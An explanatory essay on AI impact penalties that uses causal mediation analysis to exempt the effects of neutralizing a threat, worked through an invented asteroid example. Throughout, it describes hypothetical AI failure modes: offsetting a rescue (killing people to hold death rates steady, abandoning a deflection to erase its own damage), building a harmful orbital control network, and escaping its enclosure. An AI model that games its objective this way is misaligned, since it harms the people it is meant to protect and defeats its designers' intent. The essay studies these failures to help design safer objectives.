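# Path-specific impact penalties that exempt the effects of neutralizing a threat

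## Why a protective AI needs an exemption from its impact penalty

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI's objective in proportion to how much the AI changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed it because nobody can list in advance everything that a very capable AI should leave alone, and a general pressure toward small effects might prevent most disasters without such a list. The penalty can coexist with a task like filtering spam, but it conflicts with the task of preventing a catastrophe. An AI that must stop an asteroid from striking the Earth and also keep its impact low cannot do both, because the survival of a planet is an enormous impact. One proposed solution is to exempt the changes that come about because the threat is gone, while still penalizing the AI for other changes it makes to the world.

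In an early paper on the subject, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) point out that a single low-impact AI would not aim a laser to deflect the asteroid, and they suggest schemes that apply the penalty only under certain conditions. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses the same problem for a "pivotal act", here a task one AI carries out to make another AI less likely to destroy the world later. If the act works, its effects reach every galaxy the second AI would have consumed. Such open-ended mandates specify a danger to remove, but not the means or the later course of the world.

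### The penalty and its baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's utility function, the quantity that it tries to make as large as possible, as

U = u − μR

where u rewards the assigned task, R measures impact, and μ sets how heavily impact weighs against the task. They keep u bounded, with a score near the maximum fairly easy to reach, and put no ceiling on R. Otherwise the AI could justify an enormous impact by an enormous success.

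They measure impact against an inaction baseline, which is the world in which the AI never switches on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas interrupts it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. R measures how far the AI's predictions about the world given X differ from its predictions given ¬X.

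One of their candidates for R describes each possible world w by the values V_w of millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest gap in probability for any combination of values:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

A spam filter hardly changes these probabilities. But if the AI diverts an asteroid that would have ended civilization, the two sets of predictions barely overlap, because the Shanghai stock exchange would no longer exist without the AI.

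A starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was on the day the AI started. The Earth was still intact then, so a successful deflection counts as a small change. But this baseline also counts every later change as impact, whoever causes it, so it rewards the AI for preventing change. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave an example on the podcast AXRP. A simulated agent on an unrelated errand passes a conveyor belt that is carrying sushi to a person, and a starting-state penalty gives the agent a reason to push the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it. The inaction baseline removes that reason, because the person eats the sushi in the baseline world too.

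In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) set aside the starting-state baseline on the same grounds. They also note a weakness in comparing an agent's next action with doing nothing from then on. If a self-driving car does nothing as it enters a curve, it crashes. A protective AI has this problem throughout its task, because the penalty requires it to stay close to a world where the catastrophe happens.

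### Why a smaller penalty does not help

Armstrong and Levinstein do not think it safe to start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and then lower it step by step until the AI acts. Nobody knows the right scale for μ, so operators might reduce it a million times without result, and the next step might then skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. There may also be no useful range. News that the AI had done something could spread and affect AI development, economic policy and much else, in which case every action that raises u already carries a large R. Naiff and Goel add that operators may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the AI can foresee long-term effects that they cannot.

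Protective tasks pose a further problem that tuning μ cannot fix. μ is a single number applied to the whole of R, which counts wanted and unwanted effects together. If μ is low enough for rescuing the Earth to be worth the penalty, it also permits a rescue that causes some other large change, provided the combined distance from the baseline is no greater. When the baseline is a ruined planet, harming the rescued world can reduce that distance.

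### Offsetting, and a first exemption

Arbital illustrates this with a cure for cancer. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the expected distance between the outcome of the AI's policy and the outcome of doing nothing. A cure lowers the world's death rate, which increases the distance. The AI can reduce the distance by killing enough people to keep the annual death statistics where they would have been. The patients still recover, and u keeps its full value. Undoing the intended benefit of a task to reduce the measured impact is called offsetting. For a pivotal act, the penalty would also favor versions of the plan that are less likely to work.

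One of Krakovna's own test environments, which she discussed on AXRP, rewards an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so keeping it intact departs from the inaction baseline and carries a small penalty. Once the agent has collected its reward, it gains by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna suggested fixing this by rewarding every state in which the vase is whole. That stops the agent from reversing the rescue, but it would not help with the cancer cure, where the AI leaves the cured patients alone and offsets the cure's impact elsewhere.

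Designers also can't simply forbid offsetting, because some of it is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, and Krakovna counted this as offsetting too, because the agent undoes an effect that was only a means to its goal. Designers need a way to tell the effects of reaching the goal from the effects of the steps taken to reach it. On AXRP, she said the wanted downstream effects of a task are hard to disentangle from its side effects, and called this an open problem. One idea she offered was to reset the baseline once the task is complete, though she thought it "a bit hacky".

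Arbital describes the simplest form of the exemption, in which the AI isn't penalized for the further causal consequences of accomplishing its task. If a cure reduces deaths, the AI isn't penalized for the reduction and has no reason to cancel it out. The entry says this seems "to allow too much", since anything the AI builds into its method, such as self-replicating paint, also has consequences that follow from accomplishing the task. Exempting only the acceptable consequences would require designers to say which ones are acceptable, and the appeal of an impact penalty was that it promised safety without a full account of human values. The entry leaves room for a modest version, in which people approve a short list of further effects (patients feel healthier, more people are alive and using resources) and the AI minimizes all others.

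Another option is to have the AI learn the distinction. In a discussion attached to *Low impact* on the forum LessWrong, one participant proposes an agent that avoids any change it predicts a human would call problematic. Someone replies that an uncertain predictor would flag far too many changes. Ten people who each make four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day would miss a catastrophe ranked thousandth on the agent's list of flagged changes. This objection weakens as predictors improve. An explicit rule would still have the advantage that its designers could inspect it.

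### Penalties on present-day agents

Recent work keeps the basic form of the penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes side-effect methods as penalizing deviation from a baseline, often one in which the agent does nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply such a penalty to software and game-playing agents and adjust its weight after each observed loss. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks low impact above the task itself in a strict ordering of five objectives. An AI with that ranking would presumably let the asteroid hit if deflecting it counted as high impact and no higher-ranked objective required the deflection.

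Others penalize particular actions instead of change in general. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained language-model agents with a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for each rule violation that a program could detect. On a benchmark of command-line work, destructive actions fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, while the success rate stayed about the same, though low. When they trained with the penalty alone, task success dropped to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid violations is to do nothing. They call this the inaction trap, and an overly large μ produces it.

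Much current training and testing has no reliable check on side effects. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs on two agent benchmarks so that the agent also did something nobody had requested. One benchmark accepted a run that sent four payment requests when the task called for three. The other, when it checked a form once after submission, passed all 36 valid runs with an extra field filled in. OpenAI has written rules about side effects, but the rules have no formula behind them. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit harm from a model's errors. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects agents to control real-world side effects while they fill in details on their own.

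In nearly all of this work, the wanted change is small and easy to describe, such as a payment request or a repaired file. A checker can list what should change and flag everything else. Nobody can write such a list for the whole future of a planet saved from destruction, so the protective case needs a general account of what follows from removing the threat.

### Causal graphs

Causal graphs offer one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did the most to develop the formalism, and AI safety researchers already use it to study what an objective gives an AI reason to do. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) is an Oxford doctoral thesis on the subject, and the Causal Incentives group's *UAI 2023 tutorial* (2023) covers impact measures.

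A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Behind the arrows stand structural equations, one for each variable that has arrows leading into it. The equation gives that variable's value as a function of the variables at the other end of those arrows and, in most models, of background factors that the graph leaves out. Let A be the AI's plan, let T be the threat variable, which is 1 if someone or something has neutralized the threat and 0 if not, and let Y be an index of the state of the world. Then the equations

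T = f_T(A)
Y = f_Y(A, T)

correspond to a graph with three arrows: A → T, T → Y and A → Y.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. This differs from learning that X has the value x. If observatories withdraw an asteroid alert, that is good evidence that the asteroid will miss, but forcing them to withdraw the alert does not change the asteroid's path. Armstrong and Levinstein define R by conditioning on X and ¬X, which treats them as evidence, and say that they do so for simplicity. They mention counterfactual suppositions as an alternative for anyone interested specifically in causal consequences, and a causal exemption needs that alternative.

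The counterfactual value Y(a) is the value that Y would have taken under do(A = a), with the background factors as they actually were. Similarly, Y(a, t) is the value Y would have taken if A were set to a and T to t. This notation can describe combinations that no available plan brings about. For example, Y(idle, 1) is the state of the world if the AI does nothing and the asteroid misses anyway.

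A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. The plan (A) affects the world (Y) by two routes. The route A → T → Y, where T is the mediator, represents the effects of removing the threat. The arrow A → Y represents all the AI's other effects on the world, including anything it leaves behind after the asteroid is gone.

### The asteroid example

In this invented example with arbitrary numbers, the AI can stay idle, in which case the asteroid hits, or follow one of two plans that are certain to deflect it. Under the clean plan, the AI deflects the asteroid and withdraws. Under the network plan, it deflects the asteroid and keeps a control network in orbit, which leaves the people below worse off. The index Y is 0 after an impact, whatever else the AI has done. Without an impact, Y is 100 if the AI stayed idle or followed the clean plan, and 60 if it built the network.

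| Plan | Y if T = 0 | Y if T = 1 | T under this plan | Resulting Y | Penalty on total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Network | 0 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

The last column shows an ordinary impact penalty with an inaction baseline, R = |Y(a) − Y(idle)|. This is the size of the plan's total effect on Y, by every route. The penalty is 100 for the clean plan and 60 for the network plan, so the worse plan is penalized less. The network removes 40 points of the rescue's benefit, which brings the world that much closer to the ruined one in the baseline. It therefore partly offsets the rescue, whether or not the AI builds it for that purpose. A plan that deflected the asteroid and then wrecked civilization by other means would bring Y back to 0 and incur no penalty.

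In this example, no positive value of μ makes the AI choose the clean plan. Suppose that u equals some positive amount v if T = 1 and 0 otherwise. Then U is v − 100μ for the clean plan, v − 60μ for the network plan, and 0 for idling. The network plan beats the clean plan by 40μ for every positive μ. The AI builds the network if μ is below v/60 and lets the asteroid hit if μ is above v/60.

In causal terms, the rule is to penalize the effect of A on Y except for the part along the exempted path, A → T → Y. A formula for this rule should give the clean plan no penalty, because that plan affects the world only by removing the threat. It should penalize the network plan for the 40 points by which the network lowers the state of the rescued world.

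## How to separate the effects that travel along different causal paths

To apply the exemption, a designer has to divide a plan's total effect into a part that travels along A → T → Y and a part that doesn't. Statisticians and epidemiologists call this mediation analysis, and use it to study questions such as whether smoking raises the risk of heart disease by raising blood pressure or in some other way.

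The division is easy when effects simply add up. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, start from the most widely used model, in which a cause X, a mediator M and an outcome Y obey

M = αX + noise
Y = βX + γM + noise

Raising X by one unit changes Y by β directly and by αγ through M. The total effect is β + αγ, and its division into direct and indirect parts is unambiguous.

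The asteroid example has a different structure. Let N be 1 if the AI's plan includes the control network and 0 if it doesn't. Then the values of Y given earlier amount to

Y = 100T − 40NT

The last term is an interaction, because the network makes a 40-point difference only when T is 1. Those 40 points depend on both N and T, so it isn't obvious which path they belong to.

### Holding the threat variable fixed

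The total effect of a plan a, TE = Y(a) − Y(idle), covers both routes, because T is free to change along with A.

To isolate the direct arrow A → Y, one can hold T fixed at some value t and change only the plan. The result is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(t) = Y(a, t) − Y(idle, t)

With T fixed, whatever difference remains in Y must have come along A → Y.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives a medical example in which researchers want the direct effect. Doctors suspect that a birth-control pill causes thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which makes thrombosis more likely, so the total effect varies with how likely the women in a population are to become pregnant. The direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship, so researchers can apply it to other populations.

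A controlled direct effect depends on the value chosen for the mediator. For the network plan, it is 0 if t = 0 and −40 if t = 1. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) gives another example, comparing how often confirmed COVID-19 cases ended in death in China and in Italy. The paper treats the patients' age as a mediator between country and death, so it obtains a different controlled direct effect for every age group.

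Holding variables fixed cannot isolate an indirect effect. Isolating it would require blocking the direct path A → Y while leaving A → T → Y open. Fixing T does the reverse, fixing A blocks both paths, and there is no variable on the arrow A → Y to fix. For this reason, Pearl wrote in a 2000 book that the concept of an indirect effect had no operational meaning.

Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't solve the problem either. In the lucky miss, a variant of the example, the asteroid was going to miss anyway, so T is 1 whatever the AI does. If the AI builds its network, Y falls from 100 to 60, a total effect of −40. The controlled direct effect at t = 0 is 0, so subtraction attributes −40 to the path through T, although the AI did not change T.

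### Counterfactuals inside counterfactuals

In the 2001 paper Pearl found a way out, which was to stop using one chosen value for the mediator and to use the value it would have had under a particular plan. Let T(a) be the value that T takes under do(A = a). Here T(idle) is 0 and T(network) is 1. The nested counterfactual

Y(a, T(b))

is then the value that Y would take if the AI followed plan a while T took the value it would have had under plan b. When a and b are the same plan, this is just Y(a). When they differ, it describes a mixed world that neither plan would produce.

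For the network plan and the idle baseline there are four combinations:

| | T as it is under idling (0) | T as it is under the network plan (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan set to idle** | 0 | 100 |
| **Plan set to network** | 0 | 60 |

The upper left cell is the world after idling, and the lower right cell is the world after the network plan. In the upper right cell, the asteroid misses although the AI stayed idle. In the lower left cell, the asteroid has ruined the planet although a control network is in orbit around it.

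A step down a column changes only what travels along A → Y, so it measures a direct effect. A step to the right along a row changes only T, so it measures an indirect effect. Since there are two columns and two rows, each effect comes in two versions:

Pure direct effect = Y(a, T(idle)) − Y(idle, T(idle))
Total direct effect = Y(a, T(a)) − Y(idle, T(a))
Pure indirect effect = Y(idle, T(a)) − Y(idle, T(idle))
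Total indirect effect = Y(a, T(a)) − Y(a, T(idle))

In a "pure" effect, the other route stays as it would have been if the agent had idled, and in a "total" effect, it stays as the plan makes it. When the outcome is uncertain, researchers average each quantity over the background factors.

These ideas came out of epidemiology. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, recall that most papers in the field used to discuss direct and indirect effects informally. In 1986, Robins gave the first mathematical definition for exposures that vary over time. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Sander Greenland introduced the names "pure" and "total", and Pearl later renamed the pure direct effect the *natural* direct effect to stress that the mediator still varies naturally from person to person.

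Pearl uses the newer name, "natural indirect effect", for the pure indirect effect, whereas Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, use it for the total indirect effect. For the network plan, the pure indirect effect is 100 and the total indirect effect is 60, so the older names are safer here.

Pearl explains the difference between controlled and pure direct effects with the example of a patient who takes aspirin if and only if doctors give the treatment. The treatment helps this patient only in combination with aspirin. Its pure direct effect on recovery is zero, because that effect is measured with aspirin held at the amount the patient takes when untreated, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a positive dose isn't zero, because then the treatment works.

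Suppose also that aspirin alone has no effect on the disease. Then the pure indirect effect is zero as well, since an untreated patient who took aspirin would stay ill. Treating the patient still brings about a recovery, because the treatment leads the patient to take aspirin and the two work only in combination.

Pearl shows that ordinary decisions can depend on worlds that mix two plans. In one version of the aspirin story, a drug gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The manufacturer is considering removing this side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. It needs the average pure direct effect, which is the drug's average effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without the drug. Fixing everyone's aspirin intake at one level would not answer the question, because people also take aspirin for headaches that the drug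 didn't cause. Similarly, a firm that hides a decision from a competitor gets the decision's direct effect without the competitor's reaction. If it instead bluffs the competitor into believing in a decision it never made, it gets only the indirect effect, which comes through that reaction.

In the COVID-19 comparison, the effects along the two paths have opposite signs. In the figures that von Kügelgen and colleagues took from early 2020, Italy had a lower fatality rate than China in every age group but a higher rate overall, because Italy's confirmed cases were much older. The pure direct effect of "switching" from China to Italy keeps China's mix of ages and applies Italy's rate for each age group, which lowers the number of deaths. The pure indirect effect keeps China's rates and applies Italy's mix of ages, which raises the number of deaths. When the researchers followed the Italian data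 over time, the direct effect changed sign in mid-March, around when health care reportedly collapsed in parts of the country. The overall rates alone would not have revealed this change.

### Selecting arrows instead of variables

With one mediator, four formulas cover everything. Real causal graphs have many more nodes, and for these Pearl gives a general definition of a path-specific effect. Choose the arrows that make up the paths of interest. Then build a modified model that has the same equations as the original but different inputs:

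1. Along each selected arrow, pass on the value that the variable at its tail takes in the modified model, where the new plan is in force.
2. Along every other arrow, pass on the value that the variable at its tail would have had at baseline.

The path-specific effect is the value of Y in this modified model minus its baseline value.

Suppose we select the arrows A → T and T → Y, which form the exempted path. T receives the network plan and becomes 1. Y receives that 1 from T but receives "idle" along the unselected arrow A → Y, so its value is Y(idle, 1) = 100. The effect along the exempted path, called the pure indirect effect, is therefore 100. If we select only A → Y, Y receives "network" from A and the baseline value 0 from T, and the effect, called the pure direct effect, is 0. Selecting all three arrows gives the total effect of 60. The effects along the two separate paths sum to 100,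 which is 40 more than the total effect.

The method also handles cases in which holding variables fixed would be hopeless. Pearl considers a graph with the arrows X → Z, X → W, Z → W, Z → Y and W → Y, and asks for the effect along X → Z → W → Y alone. Let x be the new value of X, x* the baseline value, and z* the value of Z at baseline. Leaving out the background factors, the modified equations are

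z = f_Z(x)
w = f_W(z, x*)
y = f_Y(z*, w)

Holding Z or W constant would block the effect, which has to pass through both. Instead, Z changes and W responds to the new value, while Y continues to receive Z's old value. No intervention on Z alone could do this, because it would give W and Y the same value. Pearl concludes that choosing which signals reach a mechanism is more fundamental to causation than setting the values of variables. This defines the effect but doesn't establish whether it can be estimated from data.

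### Two values for the effect through T

The formulas give the following results for the two plans in the running example. The last row is the mediated interaction, which is the difference between the total and pure versions of either effect.

| Effect | Clean plan | Network plan |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 100 | 60 |
| Pure direct effect | 0 | 0 |
| Total direct effect | 0 | −40 |
| Pure indirect effect | 100 | 100 |
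| Total indirect effect | 100 | 60 |
| Mediated interaction | 0 | −40 |

The clean plan has a direct effect of 0 and an effect through T of 100 under any definition, pure or total.

For the network plan there are two ways to divide the total effect:

60 = 0 + 60 (pure direct + total indirect)
60 = −40 + 100 (total direct + pure indirect)

"The effect through T" is therefore either 60 or 100, depending on how the total effect is divided. Both divisions follow from the four-cell table, because there are two ways to get from the upper left cell to the lower right. If the network goes up first, Y doesn't change, because the asteroid has ruined the planet, and neutralizing the threat then adds 60. If the threat disappears first, Y rises by 100, and the network then reduces it by 40. The AI does both in a single plan, so nothing in the example favors either order.

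Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, point out that there are four ways to pair a direct effect with an indirect one, and that only these two always sum to the total effect. For the network plan, the two pure effects sum to 100 and the two total effects sum to 20. Daniel and colleagues call the choice between the two valid pairings "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts.

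More mediators make the choice harder. With two mediators, where the first can affect the second, Daniel and colleagues count four paths and eight versions of the effect along each. Of the possible combinations, 24 are valid divisions of the total effect. They applied their method to the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure through body mass index and a liver enzyme. Splitting T into several variables would likewise give designers of a protective AI more ways to divide an effect, and they could disagree about which to use.

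Some of the ambiguity comes from the direction of the comparison. Pearl proved that the total effect of going from idling to a plan equals the pure indirect effect of that change minus the pure direct effect of the reverse change. In the example, that is 100 − 40. Kawakami and Tian regard this dependence on direction as a paradox. In their illustration, smoking raises blood pressure, and the risk of heart disease depends only on the product of smoking and blood pressure. The usual way of dividing the effect then implies that taking up smoking changes the risk entirely through blood pressure, while quitting changes it entirely by the direct route.

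For a choice between two options, they average the pure and total versions of each effect. The network plan would then have a direct effect of −20 and an indirect effect of 80. For a cause that can vary continuously, such as the number of cigarettes a day, they add up the direct and indirect effects of many tiny steps, which again splits the effect equally in the smoking illustration. The averages do not depend on direction, and they sum to the total. But an impact penalty with an inaction baseline already has a direction, from idling to acting, so the paradox is less of a problem there. Averaging also splits the disputed 40 points equally without giving a reason to count half of the damage done by the network as an effect of removing the threat.

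### The four-way decomposition

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a finer division that shows where the disagreement lies. It splits the total effect into four components, using a reference value t for the mediator. Gao and colleagues write all four in terms of nested counterfactuals, and with the effects already defined their formulas become:

| Component | Formula | Network plan, t = 0 | Network plan, t = 1 |
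|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(a, t) − Y(idle, t) | 0 | −40 |
| Reference interaction | pure direct − controlled direct | 0 | 40 |
| Mediated interaction | total direct − pure direct | −40 | −40 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(idle, T(a)) − Y(idle, T(idle)) | 100 | 100 |
| Sum | | 60 | 60 |

When t = 0, the controlled direct effect is the plan's effect when the mediator is absent, which involves neither mediation nor interaction. The reference interaction comes from combining the plan with a mediator that would have been present even without the plan. The mediated interaction occurs only because the plan changes both the mediator and the mediator's effect. The pure indirect effect involves mediation alone. Changing the reference value moves points between the first two components and leaves the other two unchanged.

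The pure direct effect is the sum of the first two components, and the total direct effect adds the mediated interaction to them. The total indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction. The two divisions of the network plan therefore differ only in whether the −40 belongs to the direct or the indirect effect.

Researchers usually count the mediated interaction as part of the indirect effect. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), which concerns surveys that randomly vary several features of a choice, does this when it relates VanderWeele's components to the two-part division common in social science. This is reasonable because the mediated interaction would be zero if the plan did not change the mediator, so in that sense the effect passes through the mediator.

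Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object to treating mediated interaction as a statistical nuisance and give simplified examples in which it corresponds to something real. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. The inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so this is mediated interaction, in which the mediator does harm only while the original cause is still present. Strong radiation can instead cause pure mediation, by permanently damaging the gonads and so causing infertility long after the exposure has ended. They also give the example of clownfish, which are all born male. One male in a group turns into a female, and she can have offspring only with one of the remaining males, so the group of males is needed both to produce the female and to mate with her.

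The network plan has the same structure, except that the interaction is negative. The AI saves the people below but also builds the network that leaves them worse off. The −40 could be counted as part of the effect through T, because the network would have nobody to harm if the AI had not saved them. It could also be counted as direct, because the AI could have deflected the asteroid without building the network, and the 40 points would not have been lost. Neutralizing the threat is worth 100 without the network, and only the AI's other activity reduces that to 60.

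In the lucky miss, the AI builds the same network over the same living planet, and Y again ends at 60 when it could have been 100. But T would have been 1 whatever the AI did, so the loss is a reference interaction, and the pure direct effect is −40. When the AI itself deflects the asteroid, the same loss becomes a mediated interaction, and the pure direct effect is 0. The total direct effect is −40 in both cases. A penalty based on the pure direct effect would therefore apply to the network only if somebody or something other than the AI had removed the threat.

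## Ways to write the exemption as a penalty

A designer can build the exemption into an AI's objective by keeping the form U = u − μR and letting R measure a direct effect of the plan instead of its total effect. Each version of the direct effect has its own reference world, the hypothetical world used for comparison. An ordinary impact penalty uses the world where the AI does nothing and the asteroid ruins the planet. With a better reference world, the penalty would exempt the rescue, still count the harm from the control network, and give the AI no incentive to offset.

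### A doomed reference world

The pure direct effect gives the penalty

R = |Y(a, T(idle)) − Y(idle, T(idle))|

T(idle) is 0, so both terms describe a planet that the asteroid has struck. For the clean plan the penalty is |0 − 0| = 0, so the AI isn't penalized for the rescue and has no reason to offset it. But the penalty is also 0 for the network plan, and even for a plan that deflects the asteroid and then wrecks civilization by other means. All three plans give the AI the same utility, v, so any slight advantage would decide which one it picks. If an orbiting network made the deflection a little more reliable, the AI would build it.

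Pure direct effects suit questions in which it makes sense to hold other variables at their baseline values. Pearl relates his definition to discrimination law, where a US court put the central question as whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". The applicant's qualifications stay as they are, and only race or sex changes. Daniel and colleagues similarly say that in medical trials comparing a new treatment with a standard one, the pure versions are the easiest to interpret, because everything off the path of interest stays as it would be under the standard treatment. In the asteroid example, keeping everything else the same means keeping the asteroid on course.

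This reference world also penalizes some sensible precautions. Suppose another plan deflects the asteroid and also digs shelters. The shelters would raise Y from 0 to 20 after an impact and make no difference otherwise. The pure direct effect of this plan is 20, even though the asteroid misses and nobody uses the shelters. The AI then has a reason to leave out the shelters but not the network.

### A saved reference world

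The total direct effect gives

R = |Y(a, T(a)) − Y(idle, T(a))|

If the plan works, the reference world is a planet that the asteroid misses although the AI stayed idle, and its Y is 100.

The penalty is now |100 − 100| = 0 for the clean plan and |60 − 100| = 40 for the network plan. The AI's utility is v for the clean plan, v − 40μ for the network plan and 0 for idling, so it chooses the clean plan for every positive μ. No value of μ gave that result under the ordinary impact penalty. A real plan would have some side effects, so a large enough μ could still stop the AI from acting, but the size of the rescue would no longer push it toward idling.

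Offsetting now raises the penalty. Deflecting the asteroid and then wrecking civilization brings Y to 0, which is 100 points from its value in the reference world. In the cancer example, T would stand for a working cure, and the reference world would have the lower death rate that results from it. Killing people to restore the old death rate would move the world away from that reference. Similarly, if the agent gets no penalty for saving the vase on the conveyor belt, it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

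This formula counts the disputed 40 points, the mediated interaction, as part of the AI's direct effect. Researchers usually count it as part of the indirect effect, but they are trying to explain how an outcome came about, whereas a penalty is supposed to change what the AI chooses.

Using a single index for the state of the world leaves room for another kind of offsetting. If the AI built the network and also handed out a vaccine worth 40 points, Y would be 100 and the penalty would be 0. The measure that Armstrong and Levinstein built from billions of unrelated variables makes such trades much harder, because a gain in one variable cannot cancel a loss in another. To combine it with the total direct effect, let V(a, t) be the values of all those variables when the AI follows plan a and T equals t. Then

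R = max over w of |P(V(a, T(a)) = V_w) − P(V(idle, T(a)) = V_w)|

The rest of the comparison uses the single index Y, because the choice of reference world raises the same problems either way.

### Plans that may fail

The controlled direct effect at T = 1 gives

R = |Y(a, 1) − Y(idle, 1)|

Here the designer fixes T at 1, whatever the plan does to it. When a plan is certain to succeed, this gives the same result as the total direct effect, which is 0 for the clean plan and 40 for the network plan.

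The two formulas differ when the rescue may fail. Suppose the network plan deflects the asteroid with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the asteroid hits and ruins the planet, so the network makes no difference. The average total direct effect then has size 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36, while the controlled direct effect still has size 40.

| Penalty based on | Clean plan | Network plan | Network plan, 90% reliable | Deflect, then wreck civilization |
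|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 100 | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| Pure direct effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total direct effect | 0 | 40 | 36 | 100 |
| Controlled direct effect at T = 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

In this example, all three direct effects are weighted averages of the difference the plan makes on a struck planet and the difference it makes on a surviving one. The pure direct effect puts all the weight on the struck planet, and the controlled direct effect at T = 1 puts it all on the surviving planet. The total direct effect weights the two by the plan's chances of failure and success, respectively. Since the AI influences those chances, under the total direct effect it can reduce the penalty for its side effects by making the rescue less likely to work.

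This matters little while the AI is still choosing a plan. If the network plan succeeds with probability p, its utility is p(v − 40μ). When μ is below v/40, a more reliable rescue always has higher utility. When μ is above v/40, the plan is worse than idling however reliable it is, so the AI won't adopt it.

The problem arises once the AI can no longer avoid the side effect. Suppose it has already launched its mission when it discovers that the launch did permanent damage, which will lower a surviving planet's score by 40 points. If it completes the deflection, its utility is v − 40μ. If it lets the asteroid hit, the damage no longer matters and its utility is 0. With μ above v/40, the AI lets the asteroid hit. This is another case of offsetting, because the asteroid erases the effect of the AI's mistake. Designers might well set μ that high, because the clean plan incurs no penalty at any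 μ. Armstrong and Levinstein advise capping u but not R, which adds to the risk, since at any μ the penalty for a sufficiently bad accident would exceed the whole reward for the rescue.

Under the controlled direct effect, the AI has already incurred the 40 points and can't remove them. Finishing the rescue gives it v − 40μ and abandoning the planet gives it −40μ, so it finishes the rescue at every μ. Pearl calls controlled effects prescriptive and natural effects descriptive. Controlled effects seem the better basis for a penalty on an agent that can influence the mediator.

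The controlled direct effect at T = 1 leaves out harm done by a failed rescue. For example, a smaller asteroid might leave some survivors, with Y at 20, but the AI launches its mission by using up the food they would need after an impact. If the deflection fails, Y falls to 0, and the measure does not include this loss. A designer could compute the controlled direct effect at both T = 0 and T = 1 and penalize the larger. That would be close to Pearl's qualitative definition, under which one variable has a controlled direct effect on another if it makes a difference at at least one setting of the mediators. But the AI would again be penalized for digging shelters.

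### Conditioning on a message

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote exemptions of this kind without using interventions. They compare worlds with and without the AI that have some piece of evidence in common. X is again the event that the AI's start signal arrives, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. Suppose that the AI is supposed to act only by sending a message O, which might contain the coordinates for aiming a laser at the asteroid. Their penalty becomes

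R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

The second probability makes sense only if the same message can occur without the AI, so the design includes a backup system that sends a random message when the AI is off. The message's effects then occur in both sets of worlds and cancel out. The penalty still covers whatever the AI does by other routes, such as escaping from its enclosure and reorganizing the world.

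The exempted path here starts at the message instead of at T, which makes the exemption much wider. If the message contained instructions for building the control network, and people followed them, the network would carry no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this and call the arrangement an "unsafe output channel", meant to confine the danger to one place. *Reduced impact AI: no back channels* describes an earlier version, in which the laser is supposed to hit a comet. In the discussion of it, one participant suggests that the AI could shrink the comet instead of destroying it and steer the rest into a city. Armstrong replies that this isn't in the interest of an AI whose goal is to save humans, but he agrees that the method does not constrain the output and that something else has to.

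### Conditioning on success

The next version exempts a successful result instead of a message. It adds a second source of messages to the AI's enclosure, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selection from the internet, which sends something coherent if the AI is off. Without this source, any coherent message would be strong evidence that the AI was on, and would count as a large impact. By itself, this change only motivates the AI to imitate the other source perfectly, so the penalty also needs an event that marks success.

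One example is an AI that gives stock market advice. If the operators' fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they announce that the AI's advice was good. The penalty then compares worlds with and without the AI, counting only those in which they make this announcement. A world where the operators got rich on the AI's advice therefore has to resemble one where they got rich on a lucky random message.

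Armstrong and Levinstein condition on the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. They warn that the announcement would be a very dangerous goal, since it is only loosely connected to what the operators want. The penalty uses it to identify the successful worlds among those where the AI was never on. The announcement is a reliable sign of success in those worlds because no AI is trying to bring it about.

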